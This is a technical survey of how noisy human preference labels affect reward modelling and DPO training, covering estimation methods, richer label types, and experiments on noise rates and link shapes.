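Maximum-score estimation was designed for this kind of noise. It assumes only that the better option wins more than half the time, however much the scale of the noise varies. *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response* (Manski, 1985) shows that when utility is a weighted sum of features, the method can recover every weight up to a common factor in large samples, provided that the features vary enough. The points where the majority changes sides show how people trade one feature against another. For example, if people are evenly split between an answer with one extra factual error and an answer that is 200 words longer, then one error is as bad as 200 extra words, whatever the noise.

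This doesn't extend to a reward that can take any form. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 predict the same majorities as rewards of 10, 1 and 0, so we can't tell them apart however many labels we collect. Economists have avoided weighted sums by restricting the utility function in other ways. For example, *A Nonparametric Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* requires the function to be increasing and concave and to double whenever all its inputs double. These conditions make sense for quantities of goods but have no obvious counterpart for the text of a response.

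Maximum score also converges more slowly than Han's ranking method, even where it works. Its error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$ with $n$ labels, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for Han's method. Kallus attributes the difference to maximum score's single threshold, since it compares every index with zero to count correct signs, while ranking averages over many thresholds. Replacing the abrupt step at zero with a smooth curve speeds up convergence if the noise distribution is smooth enough. The sigmoid loss makes this replacement with a logistic curve.

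If annotators rank several options, the random utility model can still be used when the scale of the noise varies to some extent. *Semiparametric Estimation of the Random Utility Model with Rank-Ordered Choice Data* (Yan and Yoo, 2019) extends maximum score estimation to such rankings, and its estimator works even when the noise differs between people in arbitrary ways.

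## The view that annotators should give more than a binary choice

When the noise scale differs from prompt to prompt, binary labels don't show which prompt has the larger reward gap, and no loss function can recover this information from them. Some researchers therefore propose that annotators also rate each response or say how strongly they prefer one, or that several annotators judge the same pair.

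### Two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues also ask whether each response reaches a low standard of quality and whether it reaches a high one. The answers, which they call *anchor labels*, sort responses into bad, normal and good.

In their Gaussian model, a response has mean reward $r$ and standard deviation $s$. It passes threshold $\tau_k$ with probability $q_k = \Phi\big((r-\tau_k)/s\big)$. Writing $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ gives two equations, $r-\tau_1 = s z_1$ and $r-\tau_2 = s z_2$. Subtracting one from the other removes $r$, so

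$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

With thresholds at −1 and 1, a response that passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2. If it passed the lower threshold 98% of the time instead, its mean would still be 1 but its standard deviation would fall to 1.

The solution depends on the thresholds being the same for every prompt, which gives all the rewards a common unit. It doesn't need comparisons, although they make the estimates more precise.

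The thresholds must also be far enough apart. Suppose $r = 0$, $s = 1$, and sampling error moves both pass rates one percentage point towards one half. The estimate of $s$ rises to 1.04 with thresholds at −1 and 1, and to 1.34 with thresholds at −0.1 and 0.1. Very extreme thresholds also work poorly, because nearly every response falls on the same side of each one.

The method still assumes that the noise is Gaussian. A response's pass rates at two thresholds give two equations for two unknowns, so they can't show whether this assumption is wrong, but adding a third threshold could.

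Fang and colleagues first tried the method on 10,000 simulated pairs. Averaged over 20 runs, it recovered both the means and the standard deviations better than a Gaussian model trained on comparisons alone. It was still clearly better when they randomly changed 40% of the anchor labels. The simulated noise was Gaussian, matching the model's assumption.

They then trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on human comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, which measures whether a model picks the better of two responses.

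| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Gaussian, anchors from Skywork | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Gaussian, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Gaussian, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% |

These anchors came from a reward model (Skywork) and two AI judges rather than from people, and the three scored 93%, 86% and 82% on the same benchmark. The trained models may have improved because they learned from a stronger judge, not because the anchors identified the variance. The model with Flash anchors did slightly better on HelpSteer3 than Flash itself, which counts against this explanation. But a fair test would give the Bradley-Terry model the same extra information.

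A reward model also gives the same response the same score every time, so its anchor labels contain none of the randomness of human judgement. The learned standard deviation therefore can't be a clean measure of annotator noise. But when Fang and colleagues used the reward model for best-of-N sampling, penalizing responses with a high standard deviation still led to better choices.

### Preference strength as an offset

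Annotators for HelpSteer3 also say how much better the preferred response is, on a scale that runs from 1 for a slight preference to 3 for a strong one. UNM-DPO, the method in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, turns a strength of $k$ into an offset $c_k = \tau k$, where the developer chooses $\tau$. (The paper calls this offset a margin.) It combines the offset with a learned scale $q(x)$ for each prompt, in one of two ways:

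$$\text{advantage-only:}\;\; -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{m_\theta}{q(x)} - c_k\right), \qquad \text{whole-residual:}\;\; -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{m_\theta - c_k}{q(x)}\right).$$

With an offset of 2 and a scale of 2, the input to $\sigma$ is positive above a margin of 4 in the advantage-only version and above 2 in the whole-residual version. The advantage-only version fits annotators who report how strong their preference is relative to their own uncertainty. If they report the size of the reward gap itself, the whole-residual version fits better. In that version, the scale only changes how sharply the loss responds around the offset.

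Known offsets can identify the scale in the whole-residual version, but only under a condition. Suppose that the best of three responses leads the middle one by 2, the middle leads the worst by 1, and the scale is 2. If every offset is 1, the inputs to $\sigma$ are 0.5 and 0 for these two pairs and 1 for the best against the worst. The reward gaps cancel when we add the first two inputs and subtract the third, which leaves

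$$0.5 + 0 - 1 = -\frac{1+1-1}{q},$$

so $q = 2$. If the offset for the widest pair were 2, the offsets would cancel as well and any scale would fit. The general rule is that offsets identify the scale unless one can give every response a number such that each offset is the difference between two of those numbers. Strength reports that add up perfectly, as reward gaps do, are therefore no help.

The theorem also assumes that the inputs to $\sigma$ are known, but the labels provide only noisy outcomes. Only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in the HelpSteer3 training data meet the condition, and none of the 6,765 in HelpSteer2 do.

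UNM-DPO therefore predicts the scale from features of the prompt. It trains five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and computes their margins on the prompts left out. A small network then learns a scale between 0.5 and 2, which tends to be higher where these margins fall short of the offsets. According to the paper, the fitted scale may reflect an unclear task or mistakes by the auxiliary policies rather than annotation noise. Two otherwise identical prompts can also get different scales because their response lengths vary by different amounts, so the strongest version of the method divides each response's log-probability ratio by its length.

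The table gives win rates against DPO for an 8-billion-parameter model on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, with the Skywork reward model as judge.

| Method | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Offsets only | 54.8% |
| UNM-DPO, advantage-only | 53.3% |
| UNM-DPO, whole-residual | 55.8% |
| SimPO (length-normalized, no strength labels) | 58.9% |
| Length-normalized whole-residual, scale fixed at 1 | 56.6% |
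| Length-normalized whole-residual, learned scale | 65.3% |

The learned scale adds almost 9 points with length normalization but only 1 point without it. Strength labels alone look less useful, since SimPO does better than either method that uses offsets without a learned scale. These results come from a single training seed, and UNM-DPO needs the computation for five extra policies.

### The HelpSteer3 audit

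The same paper checks whether reported strength predicts anything about other people's choices. For each pair with at least three annotators, the audit sets one judgement aside and keeps the case only if all the others prefer the same response. The held-out annotator agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when they reported weak preferences (an average of at most 1.5), and 100% of the time when their average was at least 2.5. The difference is only 3.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 4.3).

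The difference could not have been much bigger, because the audit excludes every case in which the other annotators disagreed. The effect is larger on the Bradley-Terry model's scale, where an agreement rate of 96.35% corresponds to a reward gap of 3.3 times the noise scale, and 99.81%, the lower end of the confidence interval for strong preferences, corresponds to 6.3 times.

The perfect agreement is suspicious, though. None of the 3,929 held-out votes for which the other votes' average strength was above 1.5 disagreed with those votes, whereas a flip rate of 1% would produce about 39 disagreements. Filtering out pairs with widely differing judgements before publishing the data would create this pattern, and the audit would then partly measure the effect of the filter. The audit also can't show whether a strong preference means a large reward gap or one that is large relative to the noise.

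### Graded labels

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) treats strength labels as ordered categories with unknown boundaries. Earlier methods set an offset for each level of strength by hand. Llama 2's developers, for instance, tried 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four levels. The newer method learns thresholds $\zeta_k$ along with the rewards, and models the probability that an annotator's label is above threshold $k$ as $\sigma(\Delta - \zeta_k)$.

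If all prompts share the same thresholds, graded labels can reveal a noise scale that varies between prompts, by much the same algebra as anchor labels. Prompts A and B from earlier have reward gaps of 1 and 2 and noise scales of 0.5 and 2. Suppose annotators call a response "much better" when they perceive a lead of more than 3. The log-odds of preferring the better response are $\Delta/s$, and the log-odds of calling it much better are $(\Delta-3)/s$, so they differ by $3/s$.

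| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the better response | 88% (log-odds 2) | 73% (log-odds 1) |
| Call it much better | 2% (log-odds −4) | 38% (log-odds −0.5) |
| Difference in log-odds | 6 | 1.5 |
| Inferred noise scale | 0.5 | 2 |
| Inferred reward gap | 1 | 2 |

The binary labels suggest that the gap is larger on A, but the graded labels correctly show that it is larger on B. Afsharrad and colleagues don't take advantage of this because their model has one scale for all prompts.

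Their main method had the highest average score on RewardBench in three of six combinations of model and dataset, and a simpler way of using the graded labels won the other three. In a direct comparison, the main method made 282 errors, while binary labels led to 433. They also report that the average size of an error, meaning how far the worse response's reward exceeded the better one's, fell by 87%. This figure is harder to interpret because each model has its own reward scale, and a penalty on the thresholds helps keep that scale small in the graded model.

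Some of the training labels were changed to test robustness, either by moving them up or down one level or by replacing them with a random level. The average RewardBench score with unchanged labels was 0.843.

| Share of labels changed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved by one level | 0.828 | 0.829 | 0.808 | 0.846 |
| Replaced at random | 0.804 | 0.757 | 0.722 | 0.532 |

Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-level shifts systematic, but each label was equally likely to move in either direction. A one-level shift also can't reverse a preference, because the scale has a level for ties in the middle, so it is not surprising that the shifts did little harm. The score was higher with 100% of labels shifted than with 75%, which suggests that scores vary between runs by a few points by chance.

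Three of the seven levels favour the wrong response, so replacing half of the labels with random ones reverses about 21% of the preferences and turns another 7% into ties. The score then falls by about 9 points. Afsharrad and colleagues didn't train a model on binary labels with the same noise, so the test doesn't show whether graded labels make training more robust.

### Comparing preferences with each other

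Even annotators who agree on which response is better may use a rating scale differently. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid the scale by asking which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, then A's reward should exceed B's by more than C's exceeds D's. The two pairs can belong to different prompts, so the answers also help make reward differences comparable across prompts.

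Their loss for each such comparison is

$$-\log\sigma\big(m_{\text{strong}} - m_{\text{weak}}\big).$$

Training treats $m_{\text{weak}}$ as a constant, because otherwise the policy could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. It also limits $m_{\text{weak}}$ to a fixed range to keep training stable.

In the most realistic test, GPT-4.1 compared preferences from a set of 5,000, and the resulting policy won 62.2% of comparisons against DPO. A version of DPO that used the dataset's numerical scores as offsets won 56.9%. No human annotators took part, and GPT-4.1's judgments matched the order implied by the scores only 75.4% of the time.

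Replacing the strength comparisons with coin flips lowered the win rate, so they seem to contribute something. A second noise test is less clear. Chittepu and colleagues introduced errors that were more likely when two preferences were similar in strength, and made them more frequent by raising a temperature from 1 to 16. At 16, even two preferences whose gaps differ by 4 points keep the correct order only 56% of the time, but win rates stayed between 54% and 59% at every temperature. They take this as evidence of robustness, but it could equally mean that the strength comparisons contributed little in that test.

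### Several labels per pair

Developers can also collect more binary labels for each pair. If each annotator prefers a given response with probability $p$ and $m$ annotators judge the pair independently, the share who prefer it has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/m$. The table assumes a reward gap equal to the noise scale, which gives $p = 0.73$.

| Labels per pair | Variance of the share | Standard deviation | Majority is right |
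|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.44 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.066 | 0.26 | 82% |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.20 | 87% |
| 9 | 0.022 | 0.15 | 93% |
| 25 | 0.008 | 0.09 | 99% |

Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many labels. With three labels, all the annotators agree 41% of the time. When they do, the reward gap estimated from that pair alone is infinite.

No number of labels per pair can separate the reward gap from the noise scale. Repetition may also be a poor use of money. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li et al., 2025) trained AI judges to predict how often people would prefer a response. One judge trained on 50,000 prompts with one label each, and the other on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. With Gemma-2-9B, the first agreed with the majority on 87% of test pairs and the second on 83%, and the first also predicted the probabilities more accurately. However, the first judge used reinforcement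 learning and the second used supervised training, and all the labels came from Gemini-2.5-Flash playing various personas. The result is still plausible, because a model can average out noise across similar pairs. Repeated labels are harder to replace when the aim is to measure the noise itself.

### Noise in the richer labels

Richer labels take more work. Anchors require a quality rating for every response, and comparing two preferences means reading four responses. Strength reports add much less work, because many interfaces already collect them. Anchors may not be needed for every response, though. With half of the anchor labels, Fang and colleagues' smallest models still beat nearly all the models trained without anchors.

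The thresholds can vary too, which is a more basic problem. Suppose annotators are stricter on prompt B and call a response much better only when they perceive a lead of more than 6. The log-odds of that label fall from −0.5 to −2. A developer who still assumes a threshold of 3 would infer a noise scale of 1 and a reward gap of 1, when both are 2. Prompts A and B would then appear to have the same gap. Anchor labels have the same weakness if annotators hold a "good" poem and a "good" factual answer to different standards.

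Learned thresholds can correct for a habit that all annotators share, such as overstating every preference. If habits differ between annotators, a developer could fit separate thresholds for each person, but this requires knowing who gave each label and having enough labels from each annotator. Thresholds that change with the prompt are harder to deal with. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* notes that they can absorb changes in the noise scale.

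Comparing preferences directly removes the thresholds, but annotators still have to interpret "stronger". The gap in quality between the responses is larger on prompt B, but people are surer which response is better on prompt A. Annotators who take "stronger" to mean "surer" would choose A, and the policy would repeat DPO's mistake. Asking separately how much better a response is and how sure the annotator is might resolve this, but none of these methods does so.

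## How much noise harms standard training, and whether its form matters

A remedy for noisy labels is worth using only if the noise does real damage. Researchers measure the damage by corrupting a known share of labels they treat as correct, then training on the result. The original labels usually come from a reward model, because nobody knows which human labels are wrong.

### The first measurements

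In 2024, Gao and colleagues at Google made the first systematic measurement of how label noise harms language model training. They trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts and to give helpful replies in a dialogue. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true rewards. For each prompt, the reference policy wrote eight responses, which the researchers grouped at random into four pairs. They labelled the pairs, corrupted the labels, and trained the model with DPO at $\beta = 0.5$. They measured success by the trained model's win rate against the reference policy, with the same reward model as judge.

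The researchers corrupted the labels with random flips, temperature noise (Bradley-Terry draws at an adjustable noise scale), or Gaussian noise (a normally distributed error added to each reward before the comparison). For temperature and Gaussian noise, they raised the setting in small steps until the desired share of labels in a sample of 1,000 contradicted the true order. This let them compare all three types at the same noise rates, from 5% to 50%, with five to ten training runs per result.

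At noise rates below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the trained model beat the reference policy more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, training made the model worse.

The paper's abstract mentions only the steep part of this curve, where a 10-point increase in noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. A developer whose noise rate rises from 10% to 20% should expect a much smaller loss, though.

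Gao and colleagues also count ordinary Bradley-Terry randomness as noise, so their noise rates are above zero even for exactly the labels DPO expects. Those labels correspond to a noise scale of 1, which, judging by the settings they report, amounts to about 21% noise on the summarization task and 29% on the dialogue task. Reaching 40% requires a noise scale of 3.9 for summaries and 2.45 for dialogues.

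### Why the curve bends

Part of the explanation is how quickly flips use up data. Code each label as +1 if it favours response 1 and −1 if it favours response 2. If the clean labels on some group of pairs have an average of $a$, flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of them changes the expected average to

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\,(-a) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,a.$$

The signal is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, while the sampling error of an average of $n$ labels still falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Keeping the same ratio of signal to error therefore takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, which matches the growth in the bound for robust DPO.

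Raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 20% multiplies the number of labels needed by 1.8, but raising it from 35% to 45% multiplies it by 9. The summarization task had 93,000 training prompts with four pairs each, or up to 372,000 labels. By this arithmetic, those labels are equivalent to about 134,000 clean ones when 20% are flipped, 15,000 at 40% and fewer than 4,000 at 45%.

A shortage of data isn't the whole explanation, because flips also shrink the margins that DPO learns from unlimited data. Suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to two responses, and clean labels always favour the better one. After flips, DPO learns a margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. At $\beta = 0.5$ this shifts the log-odds by twice that amount, so the trained policy picks the better response with probability

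$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is also its win rate against the reference policy, leaving out cases where both give the same response.

| Flip rate | Signal left | Labels needed | Win rate with unlimited labels, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1× | 100% |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6× | 99% |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8× | 94% |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3× | 84% |
| 40% | 20% | 25× | 69% |
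| 45% | 10% | 100× | 60% |
| 50% | 0% | no number is enough | 50% |

In this example, the first ten points of noise lower the win rate by one point and the last ten lower it by 19, so the curve bends much like the measured one. Where it bends depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the win rate at 40% flips would be 98% instead of 69%, because even a small margin moves the policy a long way. Two studies with the same noise rate can therefore report very different drops in win rate if they use different values of $\beta$.

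Stronger regularization didn't help in the experiments. Gao and colleagues tried a larger $\beta$ and a higher dropout rate (the share of the network's connections switched off at random during training), two common protections against overfitting. More dropout lowered performance significantly. A larger $\beta$ generally failed to reduce the harm from noise and sometimes increased it on the summarization task. Noise already keeps the policy too close to the reference policy, and a larger $\beta$ holds it closer still, which may be why it didn't help. In the example with two responses, raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the win rate at 40% flips from 69% to 60%.

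### When training stops early

Developers usually stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum. Im and Li (2025) study this case in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* for a family of losses that includes DPO. They represent prompts as points on a high-dimensional sphere. The points form two clusters, each with a different one-word correct response. They flip a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training labels at random.

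At the start of training every margin is zero, so DPO gives every label the same weight. The first update moves the model along the average of the prompt representations, each with a plus or minus sign according to its label. Flips multiply the useful part of this average by $1-2\varepsilon$, as in the arithmetic above. Im and Li prove that, with high probability, the model stays accurate after a limited amount of training if

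$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac12 - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of labels, $\gamma$ measures how tightly the prompts cluster, and $C$ is a constant. The clusters must also point in sufficiently different directions. The share of clean test pairs that the model then gets wrong is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right),$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the representation and $c$ is another constant.

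Rearranging the first condition gives the same inverse-square law. For loose clusters, $N$ must grow at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, ignoring logarithms. The second formula depends strongly on the structure of the data. In 512 dimensions, the exponent is about −34 at $\gamma = 1$, which makes errors extremely rare, but only −2.8 at $\gamma = 0.25$.

According to the theorem, the expected error also approaches one half almost linearly near 50% noise, so each further percentage point of noise adds about the same amount of error. With tight clusters and many labels, accuracy stays nearly flat over most of the noise range and then falls steeply, but with loose clusters or few labels, the decline starts earlier and is more gradual.

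Im and Li tested these predictions on simulated clusters, with 100 runs per setting, and on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the language model on statements that an AI with a certain trait would or wouldn't endorse. The distance between the model's average representations of the two kinds of statement was 18.3 for one trait, a willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents that cannot communicate), and 5.1 for the other, a desire to remove safety precautions. Averaged over ten runs, accuracy began a roughly linear decline at a lower noise rate for the safety trait than for the acausal trade trait.

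They expect the theorem to hold when flip rates vary between prompts, with $\varepsilon$ set to the average rate. That is too optimistic if the errors fall mainly on one cluster. Suppose the average directions of the two clusters are 60 degrees apart. If 20% of labels are flipped in each cluster, the first update classifies a typical prompt from either one correctly. If 40% are flipped in one cluster and none in the other, the average is still 20%, but the first update misclassifies a typical prompt from the noisier cluster. The noisier cluster's labels push that prompt's score up by 0.2 units, while the other cluster's labels push it down by 0.5.

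### Larger models and different yardsticks

Tests on Llama models suggest that larger and better-trained models may tolerate more noise. Im and Li compared the 8-billion-parameter model with its instruction-tuned version and with a 3-billion-parameter model. On both traits, the instruction-tuned model was the most robust and the 3-billion-parameter model was the least robust. The distance between the averages fell in the same order, from 7.2 to 5.1 to 3.3 on the harder trait. Increasing the distance beyond a certain point brought little improvement.

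These results are accuracies on a task with two possible answers, so they don't translate into win rates for open-ended writing. A model trained on noisy labels can classify nearly every test pair correctly even if its margins, and therefore its behaviour, have changed much less than they would have with clean labels.

Experiments on larger models often use a baseline that makes it hard to see how much noise harms standard training. Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped, and had GPT-5.1 compare each robust method's responses with those of DPO trained at the same flip rate. The baseline gets worse as the noise increases, so a method's score could rise even if its responses didn't improve.

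One of their comparisons gives an indirect clue about DPO itself. The reported scores imply that conservative DPO, which stays especially close to the reference policy, tied with DPO on about 50% of the summarization prompts with 20% of labels flipped and 63% with 40% flipped. We would expect more ties if DPO also moved less from that policy as the noise increased.

The choice of judge also affects the size of the measured loss. Gao and colleagues used the same reward model to create the labels and to judge the results, so the judge never disagreed with the clean labels. If an independent judge reversed 20% of these verdicts at random, every difference in win rate would shrink to 60% of its size, so a 30-point loss would be measured as 18 points.

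When noise is added to human labels, some of the random flips correct existing errors. If 25% of the labels in a dataset are already wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels raises the error rate to 35%, not 45%. The increase is only ten points, but it starts closer to the error rates at which performance falls steeply. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by relabelling every pair. Im and Li chose the trait data partly because they considered it cleaner than HH-RLHF.

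The amount of data matters too. By the signal arithmetic, 5,000 labels with 40% flipped are worth only about 200 clean ones, compared with 15,000 for the summarization data in the Google study. A small dataset should therefore reach the steep part of the curve at a lower noise rate than a large one with similar pairs.

### Equal rates, similar harm

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of noise at the same rate. They concluded that the harm depends on the rate of noise, not its type. Comparing the link functions behind the three types helps show how strong this evidence is. The first three rows of the table show noise at a rate of 20% on the summarization task. The last row is a link from Kallus's experiments, discussed below, and has no matching noise rate.

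| Noise | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, scale 0.9 | 64% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
| Gaussian, closest match | 63% | 74% | 90% | 100% |
| Random flips | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Kallus's link at a shift of 1.5 | 51% | 56% | 94% | 100% |

Temperature and Gaussian noise are nearly the same here, since logistic and probit links barely differ over ordinary reward gaps. Their similar results therefore provide almost no evidence about links that are far from logistic.

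Random flips have a very different shape from the smooth links. The clean labels in this study always follow the reward order, so flipping 20% of them gives the better response an 80% chance of being labeled as preferred, regardless of how large its lead in reward is. This is an extreme case of the flattened logistic link, with the noise scale close to zero. Yet the win rate fell by about as much as with the smooth links, which is evidence that some large changes of shape do little harm by this measure.

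Im and Li also found similar patterns for random flips and temperature noise, both in theory and on Llama-3.1-8B. The assumptions of their model make this likely. In high dimensions, nearly all prompts in a cluster have almost the same reward gap, so temperature noise flips nearly all labels with almost the same probability, which makes it nearly the same as random flipping at a constant rate.

Gao and colleagues tried to remove bad labels by dropping pairs with small reward gaps, and whether this helped depended on the kind of noise. They kept only pairs where the Bradley-Terry model gave the better response a probability above some threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39, removed more than half the data. It still improved the win rate significantly at every noise rate for temperature and Gaussian noise, because most errors of these kinds fall on close pairs.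 It didn't help with random flips, which are just as common on clear pairs as on close ones. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and lowered performance for every type of noise.

Two datasets with the same noise rate can therefore do the same harm and still need different remedies. Developers can't use the filter in this form, though, because it requires the true rewards.

### When the link is not logistic

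Kallus tested links that depart from the logistic in a different way. The simulated annotators followed

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(\Delta - h)\big) + \tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(\Delta + h)\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap and the shift $h$ runs from 0 to 1.5. At $h = 0$ the link is logistic. As $h$ increases, the curve flattens around a gap of zero and then climbs steeply near a gap of $h$. The same link would arise if annotators gave a bonus of $h$ to whichever response they read first and the interface shuffled the order.

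At $h = 1.5$, the log-odds of preferring the better response are 0.24 at a gap of 1 and 2.76 at a gap of 2. A method that assumes a logistic link would estimate the second gap to be more than 11 times the first, although it is only twice as large.

In the synthetic experiment, small neural networks chose among ten options based on 20 random input features. Kallus trained each method on 1,000 preference labels and repeated the experiment 1,000 times at each of seven shifts. To compare the policies fairly, he adjusted each to the same KL budget of 0.2 and calculated its average true reward.

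All the methods did well when the link was logistic. DPO and its pairs-of-pairs version, PoP-DPO, got worse as the shift increased, though PoP-DPO declined somewhat less at small shifts. The two methods that estimate the link, OSPO and PSPO, were more robust. OSPO, which uses regression, did best throughout. PSPO, which fits an increasing curve, earned less reward than OSPO, but its performance was nearly constant across shifts.

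The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the link's shape, because a larger shift also raises the noise rate by making the labels on close comparisons more random. Kallus attributes PSPO's slight decline to this loss of information. The same loss must explain some of DPO's decline, but probably not all of it, since every method had the same labels and PSPO declined only slightly. OSPO also did best when the link was logistic, so not all of its lead over DPO can come from avoiding a wrong link.

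Kallus then ran a similar test with Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter language model. The model wrote two responses to each of 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true rewards. Kallus ran each method four times and evaluated it on 64 prompts. The results were broadly similar to those of the earlier test. The methods performed similarly when the link was logistic, and DPO fell behind as the link departed from that form. This time, PoP-DPO was the most stable alternative to DPO, while PSPO and OSPO gave noisier results.

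Kallus cautions that this experiment is small and that readers should take the results only qualitatively. Each run used only 400 labels, in 25 updates of 16 labels each. PSPO could refit its link only about twice per run, which may help explain its instability. Short training also keeps margins near zero, where DPO gives every label almost the same weight and the shape of its loss has little effect.

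The link in the Qwen3 test is also less extreme for a given shift. It leaves out the factor of 4, and Kallus rescaled the reward gaps to have a standard deviation of 1. At a shift of 1.5, the log-odds at a gap of 2 are 2.2 times those at a gap of 1, close to the factor of 2 that a logistic link would give.

### Tests on simulated robots

Zhang and Ying compared a logistic link with a linear one, in which the preference probability rises in a straight line until it reaches 1. They trained controllers for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and averaged the results over 50 random seeds. Every method updated its policy after a single comparison between two attempts at the task. The table gives the final policy's average return, meaning the total true reward per attempt.

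| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model with reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

The first three methods assume a logistic link. When the link became linear, DPO's return fell 43% on HalfCheetah but only 3% on Hopper, where the confidence intervals overlap. The return of ZPG, an earlier method by Zhang and Ying that uses the assumed link to convert preferences into reward gaps, fell 22% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper. Sign-SZPO uses only a judgment of which policy is better, and its return fell 3% and 2%. Sign-SZPO had the highest return on both robots under the linear link, and ZPG was slightly ahead under the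 logistic link.

Zhang and Ying attribute the losses to assuming the wrong link. They argue that ZPG still moves the policy in the right direction but misjudges the step size, which makes training less stable. This can't explain the results for the evolution strategy, which repeatedly changes the policy at random and keeps the version that wins. This method assumes no link, yet its return fell by 22% on Hopper and rose slightly on HalfCheetah. Changing the link must therefore have altered how useful the labels were, regardless of any wrong assumption.

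The reward-model method provides little evidence on whether the choice of link matters, because its final policy was worse than its starting policy even with the correct link. The learned reward kept rising while the true reward fell. Errors in the reward model hurt performance far more here than the difference between the two links did.

### Whether the findings conflict

The Google study found that the form of noise didn't matter, and Kallus found that it did. Much of the difference may come from what they measured. A win rate measures how often one response is better than another, but not by how much, so a policy can lose average reward without losing win rate.

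In the earlier example, three equally likely responses have true rewards of 10, 9 and 0. If annotators always follow this order but 20% of their labels are flipped at random, every pair has an 80 to 20 split. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, DPO learns rewards of about 1.94, 0.97 and 0. This places the middle response halfway between the other two, although its true reward is close to the highest.

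| Policy with a KL budget of 0.3 | Average true reward | Win rate against the reference policy, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the true rewards | 9.28 | 76% |
| Best for the rewards DPO learns | 8.97 | 80% |

The distorted policy loses about a tenth of the possible gain in reward, yet its win rate is higher because it chooses the best response more often. Win rate counts a narrow win over the middle response as much as a large win over the worst. Measuring only win rates would therefore miss the loss in reward. Kallus measured average reward at a fixed KL budget, which can detect it.

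The two kinds of noise also distort reward gaps differently. Random flips make wide gaps look smaller, while Kallus's link makes small gaps look even smaller. For example, if three responses have true rewards of 3, 2 and 0, with a shift of 1.5 and unlimited labels spread equally over the three pairs, DPO learns rewards of about 3.64, 3.31 and 0. The gap between the best two responses shrinks from a third of the full range to less than a tenth. At a KL budget of 0.3, this loses about 6% of the possible gain in average reward.

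This loss is modest for such an unusual link because the order of the responses stays correct and a fixed KL budget removes any common change of scale. A wrong link can do more harm when labels are scarce, as in Kallus's synthetic experiment with only 1,000 labels, or when a model has to generalize across many different gaps.

The results are therefore compatible. At moderate rates, random noise does limited damage to the ranking of responses, and its rate matters more than its shape. The shape matters more when a developer needs the relative sizes of the gaps between responses. Neither study tested errors concentrated on particular kinds of prompt. In the two-cluster example, such errors reversed the model's answers at an average flip rate of only 20%. Gao and colleagues tested one type of noise at a time and left mixtures to future work.

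### The link in human labels

All the experiments on link shape used simulated annotators, so they show what would happen if human labels followed a given link. How close the real link is to logistic remains uncertain. The most direct evidence is Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, which found a statistically significant but small departure from the rule that log-odds add up.

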